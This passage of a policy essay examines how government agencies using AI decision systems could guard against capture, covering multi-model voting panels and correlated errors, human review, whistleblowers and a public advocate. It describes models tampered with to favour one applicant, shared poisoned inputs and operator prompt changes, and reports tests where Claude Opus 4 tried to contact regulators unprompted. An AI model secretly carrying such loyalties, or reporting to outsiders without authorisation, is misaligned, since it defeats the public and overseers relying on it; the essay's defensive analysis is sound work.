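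A notice rule needs a remedy for violations. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, the official who investigates waste and abuse inside an agency. President Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without the required notice. A federal judge ruled in September that the firings broke the law but did not reinstate anyone. Reinstating a model would be simpler, because a court could order the agency to restore the preserved version and redo the decisions made since the change.

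### Several members, several models

The FTC's five seats offered a second protection. An interest has to win over three commissioners to control a vote, and any of the others can publish a dissent. An agency could imitate this by having three models from different companies decide each case by majority vote. The more often the models make the same mistakes, the less this would help.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*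 (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent voters. If *n* models vote and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Three models count as three votes when ρ is zero and as one vote when ρ is one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, so the nine counted as about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same questions. But that estimate treats the people as interchangeable strangers, and commissioners who went to the same schools and read the same briefings might be less independent.

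Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel much like one an agency might buy today, made up of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs of answers, each model had to pick the better answer in each pair. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, which gives

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 effective votes

The three models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, so it was wrong in 6.7% of cases. If the models' errors had been independent, two or three of them would have erred on the same case only about 1.8% of the time (3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.018). The table applies these rates to an agency with 100,000 cases.

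| Who decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| One model | 8,000 |
| Three models with independent errors | about 1,800 |
| Three models with the measured errors | 6,700 |

The agency would pay for three models and avoid 1,300 mistakes instead of the 6,200 it might have expected to avoid. Picking the better of two answers is a different task from deciding a permit, so a real agency's figures could be better or worse.

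A panel protects much better against tampering that reaches only one model. Suppose a special interest corrupts one of the three models so that it always approves Northgate, the cement company in the earlier example, while the other two keep the same error rates. When Northgate deserves a refusal, the panel now approves it if either uncorrupted model is wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.048 ≈ 0.11. Northgate therefore gets an undeserved permit about 11% of the time, compared with 100% if the corrupted model decided alone and 6.7% if the panel had not been tampered with.

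A panel of models from three developers offers real protection against a hidden loyalty planted by one company's engineer. It offers little against text that all three developers collected from the web or a misleading document that all three models read, and none against a sentence that the operator adds to all three system prompts. An agency could reduce the risks from shared web text and misleading documents by choosing models that differ more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading commercial models and smaller open-weight ones. Adding five open-weight models to a group of six commercial ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, although the smaller models were less accurate.

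Rival agencies can check each other in a similar way. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining some banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule determined which agency examined a bank at a given time, the difference probably came from the examiners, not the banks. Two agencies could compare their AI systems by exchanging a random sample of cases, but they would learn little if both had bought the same model.

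### Human review

Most governments that use AI in serious decisions promise that a person will check the result. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such checks. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Green also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, and lets vendors and agencies blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

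Recent experiments support the first criticism, with exceptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which education experts marked student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, their own marks were 22% further from the correct one if they believed that AI had produced it. A benefits officer who reviews an AI system's unjustified refusal is in much the same position.

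Other officials are more selective. Child welfare workers in a study by Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) ignored risk scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or low ones. An interest that tampered with such a system would have to make a score very high or very low to influence the workers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less likely to defer to AI than the general public, and training may be part of the reason.

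The strongest evidence in favour of human review is a randomised trial of 4,752 child-protection referrals in Northampton County, reported by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. Some supervisors saw an algorithm's risk score beside the usual case records and still made the final decision. They directed more help to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. But in a field experiment by Arni and Körtner (2026), employment office staff who received predictions of how long each job seeker would remain unemployed changed how they divided their effort in a way the designers had not wanted.

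Northampton's results show that officials can make good use of an uncorrupted tool, but not that they would notice if someone corrupted it. A supervisor who has learned to trust a useful score may be slower to doubt it after tampering.

Time is another limit. The permit engineer who must clear forty drafts in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If a proper check takes an hour, the office needs five engineers instead of one, which would use up much of the saving that justified the AI system. The patent office had the same problem before it used AI. The law requires supervisors to review junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe that review as mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy and their own targets reward output.

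Green would require that, before an agency adopts an algorithm, it justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human check works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. An agency could collect some of that evidence continuously. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A permit office could slip 100 deliberately wrong drafts into the queue. If engineers caught only 30 of them, the office would know that about 70% of such errors were getting through, and could give engineers fewer drafts or more time. The test drafts should include errors that favour large applicants, since special interests would pay for those.

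### Dissent, leaks and inspectors general

People inside an organisation often know about wrongdoing before auditors do. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases and the SEC 7%. In health care, where a federal law lets whistleblowers collect part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

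Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the value and limits of dissent when a computer makes the decisions. From 2016, the welfare agency used automated averages of annual income to calculate what people supposedly owed. The method was unlawful, and the government wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who handled the cases, recognised the problem and wrote to the head of the department in 2017, but the scheme continued until 2019. No special interest had arranged the scheme, so it wasn't capture. Taylor could see the fault only because people still worked on individual files, and nobody would be in that position if a system drafted and sent every letter.

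Inspectors general can still investigate and have the legal power to demand documents. But they depend heavily on complaints from staff, and the 2025 firings showed how easily a president can remove inspectors general. The employees most likely to see tampering now work for the vendor, so an agency should give them a direct and confidential route to its inspector general. The agency could also offer them a share of any money it recovers, as the health care law does. The vendor's contract should bar it from using confidentiality agreements to silence them.

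A model might take over some of the dissenting by refusing an improper instruction or reporting it. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was given access to email and told to act boldly, and it sometimes tried to contact regulators when it found evidence of faked drug-trial data. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude may object or decline to continue, but for now it should essentially rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic explains that it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment enough and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

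This caution is warranted because even a model that catches most improper pressure could produce mostly false reports. Suppose that 10 of an agency's 100,000 cases involve improper pressure, and that the model reports nine of them but also mistakenly reports one in every 200 of the other cases. The inspector general would receive nine valid reports and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% would be valid. Each false report could also expose an innocent applicant's private records.

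A competitor could also cause a false report on purpose by planting fake evidence of a bribe in Northgate's file, knowing that the model will read it. Refusal is risky too, because every copy of the model behaves alike. An office can keep working when one of its forty engineers refuses an order, but all the work stops when the model refuses. That would in effect give the model's developer, whom nobody elected, a veto over a government programme. And an operator who wants obedience can switch to a model that will neither refuse its orders nor report them to a newspaper.

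A narrower arrangement avoids most of these problems. The model could privately flag a case when an instruction seems to favour a named company or contradict the statute, and then continue working on it. The inspector general would receive the flags in a log that the operator can't edit. Investigators could look for clusters, since a run of 300 flags starting on the same Monday probably points to a changed instruction rather than 300 separate mistakes. They could then compare versions of the system prompt and question the person who changed it.

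### A public advocate with full access

Whistleblowers and inspectors general mostly belong to the government or its suppliers. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed bringing in an outsider. They argue that regulation often works best when an agency and a company cooperate, because the agency can forgive honest mistakes and save its penalties for persistent offenders. But cooperation requires repeated contact and discretion, which also make capture easier.

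Their answer, which they call tripartism, adds a public interest group to the relationship between the regulator and the company. The group has the right to see all the information that the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator. A company that wants a corrupt bargain must then win over the group as well as the regulator, and an official who lets an offence pass knows that someone else can act on it.

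Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the group could be captured too, so they wanted a rival group to be able to replace it if it grew too friendly with industry. They also accepted that a group could wreck useful cooperation by insisting on punishment every time.

Workplace safety offers some evidence for the idea. US law lets a workers' representative accompany government inspectors, and David Weil found in 1991 that unionised factories received more inspections, closer scrutiny and higher penalties than comparable non-union factories. Unions do more than accompany inspectors, so that right can't explain all of the difference. Wei and colleagues recommend related measures against the capture of AI policy, including better access for civil society and independent funding.

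Full access would be more useful with an AI administrator than it was with an official, whose mind nobody could copy. An agency could give an advocate the model, every version of its instructions and the past files. The advocate could then run the Northgate test without asking the vendor or waiting for a lawsuit. A right to sue would also help the 100,000 claimants who have each lost $300, since none of them would have to hire a lawyer alone.

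The same access would be valuable to applicants. If Northgate's consultants obtained a copy of the model, they could keep rewriting an application until the model approved it. The agency should let the advocate work only on the agency's secure computers, with legal penalties for leaks, and should remove private details from the files. Publishing the standing instructions is less risky, because applicants who learn the rules that way will probably at least follow them.

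Funding the advocate is the hardest part. *Hall of Mirrors* suggests that charities might not stay independent of their corporate donors, and the same could happen to an advocate that relied on company grants. An advocate that depended on the agency's budget might hesitate to embarrass the agency. A common fund like the one proposed for evaluators would avoid both problems if neither vendors nor the agency controlled it. A fixed term of perhaps four years, followed by an open competition for the role, would let rival groups challenge an advocate that had found nothing wrong.
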